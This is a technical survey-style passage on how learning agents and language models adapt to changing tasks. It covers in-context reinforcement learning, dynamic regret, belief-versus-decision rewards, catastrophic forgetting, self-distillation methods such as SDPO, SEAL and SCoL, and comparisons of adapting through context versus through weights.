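*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys work on this harder problem. In-context reinforcement learning agents improve from their record of actions and results while their weights stay fixed. Non-stationarity means that part of the task, such as the rewards or the effects of actions, changes while the agent is working.

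They point out that a good score on a new task doesn't establish that an agent has adapted, because it may have ignored its record altogether. Their test gives the agent the same observation o with two different records, C and C′, where C contains better evidence about the current situation. Two things should then hold:

D(π(·|o, C) ‖ π(·|o, C′)) > 0 and J(π; C) > J(π; C′)

D measures how far apart the two sets of action probabilities are, and J is the reward that the policy earns. The first condition requires the record to affect what the agent does. An agent could satisfy it by reacting to irrelevant changes in a prompt's wording, so the second condition requires the agent to earn more with the better evidence. When the situation can change, the record should also contain evidence from both before and after the change, and the agent should follow the evidence that still holds.

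Average reward doesn't always show whether a system adapts to new information. Suppose two agents each make 500 pulls, choosing between two levers. One lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the levers swap odds once. The first agent responds to the swap immediately but pulls the wrong lever 5% of the time throughout. The second never pulls the wrong lever by accident but takes 25 pulls to switch after the swap. Both are rewarded on an average of 77% of their pulls.

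Run and Ding recommend dynamic regret, which compares the agent's reward with that of a player who always knows the current best action. It doesn't distinguish the two agents in this example, because that player would earn 400 in total and both agents earn 385, giving each a regret of 15. Run and Ding also recommend recovery time, which does distinguish them. It is the number of steps after a change until the agent's average reward over a short window reaches a chosen share of the best possible. With a window of ten pulls and a target of 90%, the first agent's recovery time is 0 and the second's is 24.

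As in the earlier example of the two levers, an agent trained on unchanging tasks can let a long run of old wins outweigh a few recent losses. This resembles DreamerV2's averaging of old and new rewards, but it happens in the agent's input. Run and Ding list other ways a record can mislead. The agent may copy an action sequence that earned a high reward under the old rules. A retrieval system may fetch a memory that looks relevant but is out of date, or a summary may leave out the one event that revealed the change. But an agent that discards old evidence too readily must start from scratch when the old conditions return. A longer record may therefore help or harm, since it can add both useful and outdated evidence.

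According to the survey, studies of unchanging tasks usually omit dynamic regret or treat it as secondary, often do not measure recovery time, and rarely test whether outdated evidence harms decisions. It recommends comparing how the same agent handles the same changes when given a short record, the full record, only recent events, retrieved memories, deliberately contaminated memories, or a record cut to start exactly when the change occurs. The cut record is especially useful for diagnosing failures. If the agent does well with it but badly with the full record, old evidence is the problem. If it does badly with both, it probably can't learn the new conditions at all.

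They also ask for two tests, one in which the agent should discard old evidence and another in which the old conditions return. An agent that uses only recent events could pass the first test, and one that never discards anything could do well on the second. Ye's experiment with failing tools included both kinds of change.

### Rewards written into a language model's prompt

General-purpose language models might already be able to learn from a record of rewards without being specifically trained to do so. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) claim this in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, named after DeepMind's slogan. They give a model a task, let it answer, and attach a number labelled "Reward" to the answer. The next prompt repeats the task and includes as many of the earlier answers and their rewards as fit. In one version, the instructions alternate between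 asking for an answer different from every earlier one and asking for the best answer based on the record. In another, the model chooses which of the two to do.

Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 100 problems from the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 1, 3, 4 and 6 give 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). They also tested the method on creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. They report significant improvements over other methods, including taking the best of several independent answers, and Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its work in words and tries again. Performance dropped when they removed the rewards or shortened the record.

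A model might improve simply by seeing its earlier answers and trying something else, so removing the rewards is an important control. The drop in performance without them suggests that the rewards helped. In the Game of 24 and the writing task, however, the same model produced the rewards by judging its own answers. These rewards added no new facts, so the improvement there must have come from using existing knowledge better. The tasks also stayed the same between attempts, so the model never had to recognize that an answer had stopped earning a high reward.

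Language models can also be an expensive way to learn from rewards. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary bandit algorithms that received text as lists of numbers, called embeddings. Overall, the ordinary algorithms matched or beat methods based on language models at a fraction of the cost. But in a simulated film-recommendation task where the reward depended on features of the text, the best method based on a language model had lower regret (2.6) than two standard algorithms (8.2 and 10.2). When the reward was a simple function of numbers, the standard algorithm LinUCB did best.

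The winning method in the text-based task asked the language model several times how much reward each option would give, then used a fixed formula to choose the option with the highest value of average prediction + β × spread. The spread between the predictions replaced UCB's bonus for rarely tried options. Using a formula to choose avoids the weakness of Schmied and colleagues' models, which often ignored their own calculations. The tests used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which date from 2024, so newer language models might compare more favourably.

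### Rewarding an agent for waiting until it knows

If an agent forms the right belief and then acts against it, a reward for the final result gives little guidance about where it went wrong. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) address this using reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB). They train agents in simulated games where the computer can calculate exactly what the evidence so far supports.

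In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of one half. The simulator works this out with Bayes' rule:

b(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) ∏ p(o | θ, actions so far)

Here θ is a possible location, p₀(θ) is its probability at the start, and the product runs over everything the agent has observed. A "teacher" program then compares answering now with looking further. For a player who reads the evidence perfectly, guessing between two cups is worth log 0.5 = −0.69. Lifting one more cup settles the question at the price of a short delay, which costs about 0.2. The teacher therefore prefers to lift. The reward for the agent's action u is

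R = log π*(u | b)

where π* is the teacher's policy. In this position, lifting cup 2 or 4 scores 0 and naming cup 4 scores −7.42. Naming it scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there, because the reward depends on the evidence and not on luck.

Before each action, the agent also lists the answers it still considers possible. Standard RLVB does not score this list, but a variant does, partly through the sum Σ b(y) log b_L(y), where b_L spreads the probability evenly over the listed answers. Listing cups 2 and 4 gives −0.69, listing all four gives −1.39, and leaving out a cup that is still possible gives a large penalty.

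Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, with 4 to 8 billion weights. The training games came from HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks. The other two sets of tests were new to the models. In Pro-Worlds the agent explores a large picture through a small window, and in RoboQuest it searches and tests objects in a simulated kitchen. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three models:

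| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| None, but the model lists possible answers | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Imitation of the teacher's winning games | 28.4 | 17.1 | 38.4 |
| Reward for the final answer (group method) | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Final reward plus a language model's grades for beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

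Rewarding the final answer gave weak results even though it also favours lifting another cup, since a guess between two cups wins only half the time. The signal is noisy because half of those guesses still earn the full reward. By the end of training, 19% to 53% of the groups also contained no winning episode and so gave no signal. With RLVB, only 2% to 14% of groups gave none. The experiment establishes that these models learn much faster with RLVB, but all the runs had at most 50 updates, and a model trained for longer with the final-answer reward might still have learned to wait.

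RLVB's gains came almost entirely from agents waiting for more evidence before answering. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still contained several answers, the untrained models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the test. After RLVB, they did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. Given the same amount of evidence, the trained agents' answers were no more accurate than before, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate. Their lists were not consistently better either.

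A simple rule that makes an agent reconsider its answer did not have the same effect. The software around every agent already rejected its first answer and asked it to check. This raised the untrained models' scores on RoboQuest by 6 to 11 percentage points, but changed them by less than 2 points on the other two tests. The agents often repeated the same answer.

RLVB also taught some agents to wait too long to answer. In Minesweeper, they kept making moves that revealed nothing and often never answered. Across HiddenGames, 19% of the trained agents' episodes ended without an answer, compared with 7% before training.

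### Whether better beliefs lead to better decisions

When Sin and colleagues rewarded the lists as well as the actions, the lists became more accurate in HiddenGames for two of the three models, but none of the models gave more correct answers. For one 4-billion-weight model, adding the reward for beliefs left accuracy on HiddenGames about the same and lowered it on RoboQuest from 55.5% to 45.8%. Rewarding only the beliefs lowered RoboQuest accuracy further, to 19.7%. The model trained with both rewards produced more accurate lists but relied on them too much, answering almost every time its list contained one name, even when the evidence still allowed several.

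Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same question in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using decisions with known losses. Suppose the true chance of hail is 30%, and the loss is 8 for a missed hailstorm and 2 for a false alarm. The expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from warning and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 from staying silent, so the right decision is to warn. A model that puts the chance of hail at 10% would expect a loss of 1.8 from warning and 0.8 from staying silent. It would stay silent, which is the wrong decision but the one that follows from its mistaken estimate.

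They used three rewards:

belief reward = 1 − (p̂ − p*)²

decision reward = 1 − [L(â, p*) − L(a*, p*)] / M

alignment reward = 1 − [L(â, p̂) − L(a_p̂, p̂)] / M

Here p̂ is the probability the model states and p* is the true one. L is the expected loss from an action, â is the action the model chose, a* is the best action, and a_p̂ is the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were true. M, the largest possible loss from a wrong action, is 8 in this example. The silent model gets a belief reward of 0.96, a decision reward of 0.875 and an alignment reward of 1. Alignment training therefore rewards a model for acting consistently with its stated probability, even when both the probability and the action are wrong. A more accurate belief may also fail to improve the decision. In this example, the best decision changes when the stated probability crosses 20%, so moving it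 from 10% to 18% makes the belief much more accurate without changing the decision.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on tables of data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. They asked for the decision either in a separate conversation or in the same one, after the model had stated its probability. The table gives the fall in the average loss from bad decisions, as a percentage of the largest possible loss:

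| What training rewarded | Weather, separate | Weather, same conversation | Clinical, separate | Clinical, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 2.4 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Decisions | 18.4 | 3.2 | 18.0 | 7.3 |
| Beliefs in half the examples, decisions in the rest | 15.9 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 8.9 |
| Beliefs, then decisions that match them | 0.8 | 12.2 | 4.2 | 11.4 |

Belief training made the model's weather estimates much more accurate. If the model had always acted on its stated probabilities, its loss would have fallen by 12.5 points. It achieved most of that improvement when it decided in the same conversation where it had stated the probability, but very little when it decided in a separate one. Decision training worked best when the model chose directly, and much less well when the model had to state a probability first. On the tables of data, belief training helped more than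 decision training in both formats.

With Llama 3.1 8B on the weather task, belief training improved the stated probabilities but made the decisions worse. The loss rose by 4.2 points in the same-conversation format and by 22.8 in the separate-conversation format, though the larger figure is doubtful. Both formats use the same question about beliefs, so the part of the loss due to inaccurate beliefs should have changed by about the same amount in each, but the paper reports that it fell by 5.3 points in one and 46.6 in the other. Even the smaller rise is evidence that accurate beliefs can fail to help, or can do harm, if the model can't use them well.

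According to both papers, accurate beliefs and good decisions are separate skills, and reward can improve either one without the other. Similarly, reward improved the small models' choice of tools in the puzzle study but made their probabilities less accurate as estimates. A system's ability to report a change correctly is therefore weak evidence that it will act on that change. Training half the time on beliefs and half on decisions gave the steadiest improvement across Sun and colleagues' formats.

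### Changes unlike those in training

A common objection is that such systems have only learned to recognise situations from their training. The mathematical argument about Bayes-optimal agents partly supports this objection, since it applies only to the kinds of change that occurred in training.

Song and colleagues cite a result from Algorithm Distillation against the objection. The transformer was trained on bandit problems in which the rewards favoured the odd-numbered levers 95% of the time and the even-numbered ones 5% of the time. It also improved on test problems that reversed these proportions, so it can't simply have memorised which levers to pull. But an agent that starts with odds of 19 to 1 against the even levers needs only three results that each favour them by four to one, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is more than 19. The test shows that evidence can overcome a strong expectation,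 but training had occasionally rewarded the correct answer. AdA's test tasks were new, but most came from the same generator as its training tasks.

Sun and colleagues changed the decision problem after training. In the clinical task, they added a third option, to defer the decision. Decision training on two options still reduced the loss by 12.3 points for Qwen and 7.2 for Llama when the models decided in a separate conversation. In the data-table task, they trained Qwen on some balances of costs and tested it on others, and the gains were similar on both. Part of that result is unsurprising, because belief training doesn't involve costs and so shouldn't favour the ones used in training.

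In the RLVB experiments, one skill carried over to new tests and another did not. The agents learned to delay their answers in HiddenGames, and did the same in the unfamiliar pictures and kitchens, where their scores rose by 11 to 33 percentage points. In a further experiment on one model, Sin and colleagues changed the training so that it also discouraged steps that revealed nothing. The share of useful steps rose from 21.2% to 28.0% in the games used for training, but stayed at about 5% in Pro-Worlds and 21% to 22% in RoboQuest. Where to look depends on the particular world, while deciding when to stop looking requires much the same comparison everywhere, between what the agent knows and what it needs to know.

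The objection is therefore too strong if it means that nothing carries over beyond the training tasks. It remains largely untested for new kinds of change, since the hidden cylinder never moved during an episode and the chance of hail did not shift between questions. A direct test would train an agent on tasks in which rewards move and then, with its weights fixed, reroute the paths to those rewards, as Momennejad and colleagues did with people. The variety of the training tasks would probably matter too, as it did for Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents.

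## Training that writes new information into the weights

A system that adapts with fixed weights keeps what it has learned only as long as its memory lasts. Changing the weights can make the information permanent without taking up room in the system's input. But changing them also risks catastrophic forgetting, which affects language models as well as the simulated agents that trained in one corner of their world.

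### Why reward-based training forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reward-based training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written answers. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

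With either method, settings that make a model learn more also make it forget more. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs that each method could reach. Reward-based training improved the new skill with almost no loss of the old ones. Supervised training reached similar scores only when the model lost much of what it could do before. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp drop in other skills.

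They looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. The best one was how far the model's answers to the new task had drifted from those of the original model:

drift = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of response y, π(y) is the trained model's, and the sum runs over all responses. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the prompts of the new task. The calculation uses no old tasks, so it is practical for models with more abilities than anyone could test.

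Suppose that answers A and B are both right and C is wrong, and that the original model gives them probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. One trained model gives them 82.5%, 16.5% and 1%, and another gives them 1%, 98% and 1%. Both are right 99% of the time, but the first has a drift of 1.2 and the second has a drift of 3.2. An idealised form of reward-based training produces the first model, because it raises the probabilities of the right answers in proportion to how likely they already were. Supervised training produces the second if all the written answers are B.

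The researchers tested the idea on a task small enough to train to completion many times, using a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even answer as correct for an even digit and any odd answer as correct for an odd digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for between 34% and 58%. In the language models, drift accounted for 71%.

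The researchers also calculated the correct labels that would cause the least drift and used them for supervised training of the small network. It forgot less than the reward-trained network. So a network can limit forgetting without any reward if the answers it learns from are close to those it would have given.

Reward-based training uses such answers automatically, since the model writes its own attempts. It also learns from mistakes, unlike supervised training, and another team had proposed that this explained its advantage. *RL's Razor* tested the two explanations by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. A model trained only on its own correct attempts retained old abilities about as well as one trained with the full group method. A model trained on both good and bad examples from outside sources forgot about as much as one trained with supervised training. The source of the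 examples therefore mattered more than whether they included mistakes.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training with an all-or-nothing reward ends at the policy that has drifted least among those that are always correct. The theorem measures drift with the roles of the two models exchanged, but that version predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, accounting for 93% of the variation, so the mismatch only slightly weakens the explanation. They say they do not know why drift on a new task should disturb old knowledge, or whether the relation between drift and forgetting holds for the largest models.

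This conservatism is less helpful when the new information contradicts an answer the model almost always gives. In the theorem's measure, a policy that always answers correctly must drift by at least log(1/p), where p is the original probability of a correct answer. This minimum is 0.5 in the example with A and B, where p is 60%, and 9.2 for an answer the model would have given once in 10,000 attempts. Learning a surprising fact therefore requires a large change on that question, and the aim is to keep the change from spreading to other questions.

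Tests on agents point the same way as the original comparison. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, trained a 7-billion-weight model with reward on one task and then used several methods to teach it another. One task was to carry out household chores in a text game, and the other was to buy products on a simulated shopping site. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Training on the second task | Chores (first task) | Shopping (second task) | Shopping (first task) | Chores (second task) |
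|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 24.2 |
| Supervised | 69.3 | 18.3 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
| Reward | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| Supervised, then reward | 70.3 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| TSRL | 75.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 85.2 |

TSRL uses the ordinary group method unless all eight attempts at a problem fail. Equal rewards would then teach the model nothing, so TSRL brings in outside information by adding supervised training towards an expert's solution. This supervision gets weaker as training goes on. In both training orders, models trained with TSRL learned more than those trained with reward alone and kept the first skill at least as well.

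Scores on old tests may also exaggerate how much a model has lost. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which some of the apparent forgetting was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it properly to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers prevented most of this.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

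Reward-based training preserves old abilities, but each reward carries little information, and a fact the model never guesses earns no reward at all. Supervised training can supply the fact but forgets more. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combine the advantages of both by using one model in two roles:

1. Give the "student" a question and let it write an answer.
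2. Give the "teacher", a copy of the same model, the question together with a worked example or a relevant text.
3. At each point in the student's answer, compare the probabilities that student and teacher give to every possible next token.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights slowly towards the student's, and repeat with another question.

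The student later has to answer without the extra material. It trains on its own answers, as in reward-based training, but the teacher can provide much more information than whether those answers were right.

The method also amounts to reward-based training with an unusual reward:

r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

where x is the question, c is the extra material and y is the answer. An answer earns a positive reward if reading c makes the model more likely to give it. Suppose that the model gives "Mandalay" a 1% chance as the answer to a question about the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, and a 90% chance after reading an article about it. The reward for "Mandalay" is log 90 = 4.5. An answer that falls from 60% to 2% gets −3.4.

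The training step compares all possible next tokens, including those the student did not choose, so it can reinforce "Mandalay" before the student has ever said it. Without this, the method would have the same trouble as the small models that never tried the hammer. In the version that worked best, training strongly raises the probability of a token to which the teacher assigns a high probability, even if the student has almost never used it.

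For a test with new facts, the researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the training data of their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended. They compared self-distillation with training on the articles as ordinary text, with supervised training on questions and answers, and with simply putting the right article in the prompt. The indirect questions needed the new facts without naming them, such as which countries required international aid in 2025. These are the percentages of correct answers:

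| Method | Every detail right | Correct, with no false statements | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Supervised training on answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The result for indirect questions is encouraging, because Lampinen and colleagues' networks could seldom use facts stored in their weights for purposes they had not been trained for. The method first has the model adapt to the text in context, then trains the weights to reproduce the effect. However, the original model knew none of the answers, so the experiment tested whether a model can add facts and gives little evidence about whether it can replace ones it is sure of.

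In another experiment, one model learned tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised training its earlier skills declined as soon as the task changed. Training the student on answers the teacher had written in advance worked less well than correcting the student's own answers. This result agrees with the explanation in *RL's Razor*.

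The method works better when the model is already good at using information in its input. On the science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised training, a 7-billion-weight model did four points better, and a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised training. The researchers also had difficulty teaching a model to reason in writing if it had not done so before, because the teacher stayed close to the model's existing style.

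### When the teacher learns from failure

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without written examples. In its method, SDPO, the model attempts a problem several times. The teacher then receives one of the successful attempts or, if every attempt failed, any feedback from the environment. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of the student's own attempt.

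If eight attempts at a program all crash, they get equal rewards, so the group method learns nothing from them. With SDPO, the teacher also sees the error message, which might show that the program tried to access the tenth item in a list of nine. The teacher may then give a lower probability to the line that caused the crash. Hübotter and colleagues report that the method avoids catastrophic forgetting and works better with stronger models, which are presumably better at interpreting error messages.

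Feedback does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested SDPO on writing efficient programs for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% when its teacher received error messages and running times, and 30.4% when its teacher received only the prompt. The paper reports that the prompt-only version scored higher in all three runs, but the scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. It suggests that feedback may add little in tasks like this one, where the reward already measures how fast each program runs.

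Forgetting is a more serious challenge. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Denser ≠ Better* that models learning a series of tasks forgot more with SDPO than with the ordinary group method, and that SDPO training sometimes collapsed altogether. Both methods train on the model's own attempts, so training this way is not enough to protect old abilities. The failures coincided with larger changes in the model's weights and responses. This supports the link between drift and forgetting in *RL's Razor*, but it limits the claim that training on a model's own attempts keeps drift small.

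The paper attributes the problem to a feedback loop between student and teacher. If the teacher has a slight bias toward some irrelevant pattern, the student learns it. The teacher's weights follow the student's, so the teacher's bias grows and the student learns the pattern more strongly. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had seen a mild example, in which students began answers with "Based on the text..." although they had been given no text. They suppressed this by not training on the first few tokens of each answer.

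According to *iSDFT* (2026), ordinary self-distillation treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete answer at every step, though they could serve only as a direction in which to move. The model therefore changes as readily as the method allows, which helps when the teacher is given a reliable article but is dangerous when it misinterprets an error message. *Denser ≠ Better* similarly concludes that self-distillation works when the teacher is stable and its token-level guidance is reliable.

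### Rewarding a model for learning well

Reward can also train the process by which a model updates itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model called SEAL reads a passage and writes its own training data, for example a list of statements that follow from it. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several sets of notes on a passage.
2. For each set, a copy of the model trains on the notes.
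3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model receives a reward for notes whose copy did well, and becomes more likely to write similar ones.

On questions about Wikipedia passages, training on SEAL's notes raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. SEAL's notes also worked better than notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 presumably writes more polished notes, but it hadn't been trained to write the kind this particular model learned from best. The gain in accuracy isn't all due to reward, since notes that restate a passage in several ways may help even when an untrained model writes them.

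In a second test, on simplified visual puzzles, SEAL also chose its own training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a system could in principle modify itself in many other ways. Both that paper and SEAL restrict the choice to training data and settings because the full range of changes would be too hard to search.

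Training on SEAL's notes can still overwrite what the model learned from earlier updates. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, address this by training a model, SCoL, to choose which of its layers to update. SCoL reads a passage and names up to ten layers. A small set of additional weights on those layers then learns from notes on the passage, while the rest of the network stays unchanged.

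During training, the model proposes ten lists of layers for each passage, and a separate copy tries each of them. The reward for a list is

r = (accuracy on the new passage) − λ × (average loss of accuracy on earlier passages)

where λ sets how much forgetting counts. Suppose that λ is 1. One list gives 80% on the new passage but lowers accuracy on earlier ones by an average of 10 points, so its reward is 0.70. Another gives 75% and does no damage, and its reward of 0.75 is higher. The model keeps the better update and goes on to the next passage with its new weights.

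After 50 passages, the researchers return to the model as it was before the first passage and train it to prefer the lists that scored higher. The model must learn to make choices that still work after its own updates have changed it. This is meta-reinforcement learning, like the training of the bandit players, except that the model stores new information in its weights instead of in a temporary memory.

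Wang, Gupta and colleagues report that SCoL learned new passages and retained old ones better than ordinary training on one passage after another. It also worked on longer series of texts than those used in its training. It tended to choose layers where small changes affect the model's predictions most. This is surprising because a well-known way to prevent forgetting is to protect the most sensitive weights from change. One possible reason is that a sensitive layer can store a fact with a smaller update.

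In both methods, the reward indicates only which notes or which layers led to better answers afterwards, not what a passage says. A choice among ten lists of layers provides at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, too few to describe even a short passage, but a model can learn a useful habit from such choices over many passages. When a model trained with SEAL or SCoL later reads a new passage, it gets the facts from the text, and the habit determines how they enter the weights. The limit on how much information a reward carries is therefore a much smaller obstacle here than when the reward has to teach the facts.

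Both methods require a way to measure whether an update worked. SEAL based its reward on questions with known answers, as did SCoL in its main experiment. A second version of SCoL needs no questions, so it can train on unlabelled documents. It rewards an update for making the new text more predictable to the model without making earlier texts less predictable. However, a model can predict a sentence well without being able to use the information in it.

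### Context, weights or both

Most of these methods are alternatives to other ways of changing the weights. A developer must also decide whether to change the weights at all, because a system can instead keep its earlier experience in its input. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the options directly with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights.

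The agent worked on 109 tasks in four settings. It repaired bugs in one code library, managed files through the programming interfaces of simulated apps, measured temperatures in a text-based laboratory, and corrected queries to one database. Tasks in the same setting had a lot in common, so an agent that learned how the database was organised, for example, could reuse that knowledge. The agent made 16 attempts at each task. The first round of attempts counted towards its score before it learned anything from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

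Agents that adapted in context saw records of earlier attempts, including the feedback. Those that adapted in weights trained a small set of additional weights, using either the group method or SDPO. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five orders of the tasks. All rows with context use the policy that did best on its own, which was to keep one successful attempt per task until the memory was full:

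| What changes | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by reward | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and reward | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

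Context raised the average by 20.6 points, and reward-based training raised it by 8.2. Adding reward to the best context policy gained another 2.2 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in either figure. Reward helped more when the memory also contained failed attempts. It raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved results in all 20 combinations of setting and task order. Reward may have compensated for a less carefully chosen memory.

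Records of past work let agents spend fewer steps exploring code, looking up documentation and searching the laboratory, but also made them more careless. With the database, they more often submitted queries without testing them first. Reward-based training restored some of this checking, and the agents still made few unnecessary lookups.

In one example, agents had to split a $119 electricity bill among a user and three roommates. On its first attempt, the agent with context alone asked each roommate for $31.25. The agent with context and reward calculated $119 ÷ 4 = $29.75, sent the requests and checked them before finishing. The agent with context alone succeeded in ten of 16 attempts, while the agent with context and reward succeeded in all 16. Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that they have not shown the checks caused the improvement. An experiment that forced or prevented the checks would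 help determine whether they did.

SDPO usually failed to restore the checking. The researchers suggest that its teacher relies on in-context adaptation, so it may take the same shortcuts as an agent with a record of past work and train the student to take them too. This would also explain why SDPO led to fewer exploratory database queries without improving the answers.

The comparison covers only 21 to 44 tasks in each setting, and learning in the weights is slow and may need more. Reward alone matched context in the database setting, which had the most tasks, but the settings differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to the number of tasks. The group method also relied on 16 attempts at every task, and a deployed assistant can rarely repeat a task such as sending an invoice that many times to see which attempt works.

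### Facts that change

The four settings stayed the same while the agents worked in them. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, included facts that do change. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and picked out facts that changed from one copy to the next and others that didn't. They then used each of eight methods to update Qwen3-8B three times, and scored its answers to questions about both kinds of fact from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the correct answers.

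GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.24 after the last update, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reward-based training with the group method gained less, an average of 1.6 points out of 100 over the original model, but without doing worse on the unchanged facts. A small gain would be expected if reward can only reinforce new answers that the model sometimes guesses.

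Harrington and colleagues also report that self-distillation was poor at teaching new facts and damaged old ones, with the score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. However, their version omits the main part of the original method, which is giving the teacher the new information in its input. Their teacher is the model from the previous stage without that information, so it trains the student towards outdated answers. Their "SDPO" is also a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These results are evidence against keeping a model close to its earlier version when facts change, but they do not test a teacher that has the correction in its input.

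The ranking reversed on another kind of change. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Reward-based training made its predictions worse for both past and future years. The modified self-distillation stayed about 50% accurate on past years and reached about 62% on future years. Share prices depend on much besides the report, so rewarding a correct guess often reinforces a bad reason. A method that updates slowly has an advantage here, just as a low learning rate helps an animal whose food arrives irregularly.

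### Whether the weights must change after release

Some researchers hold that a system with fixed weights can never adapt well enough. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, of Oak Lab, give one reason in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that the world is vastly larger than any agent in it, so the agent can't store the right response to every situation and has to approximate. An agent that keeps learning can fit its approximations to the part of the world it is in and replace them when it moves on. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that agents should learn continually from experience, with no separate training phase. A 2026 position paper on deployed reinforcement learning also says that learning should continue after release.

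Patel had reached a similar view from using language models in his own work. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that the models do not improve over months as an employee would, and that this limits their usefulness more than any lack of intelligence. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by having each new student read notes on how the previous one failed. By December 2025 he expected partial solutions soon, but thought models could take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

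Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued the opposing case in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He thought the lack of continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and in-context adaptation could give systems most of the ability they need. A context of a million tokens already holds what a person would need days to read, and he regarded making it longer as an engineering problem. He also thought there was a good chance that developers would solve learning after release within a year or two. Hou and colleagues describe a shift in research towards memory, skill libraries and other parts of the harness, which fits his expectation that much can improve outside the weights.

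Mirtaheri and colleagues' results favour Amodei's position for the kind of work they tested. Context improved performance more than twice as much as weight updates did, and adding the updates to the best memory helped little. The context held plain records of past attempts, which also did well in Continual Learning Bench. A better way of choosing what to keep might improve the results further.

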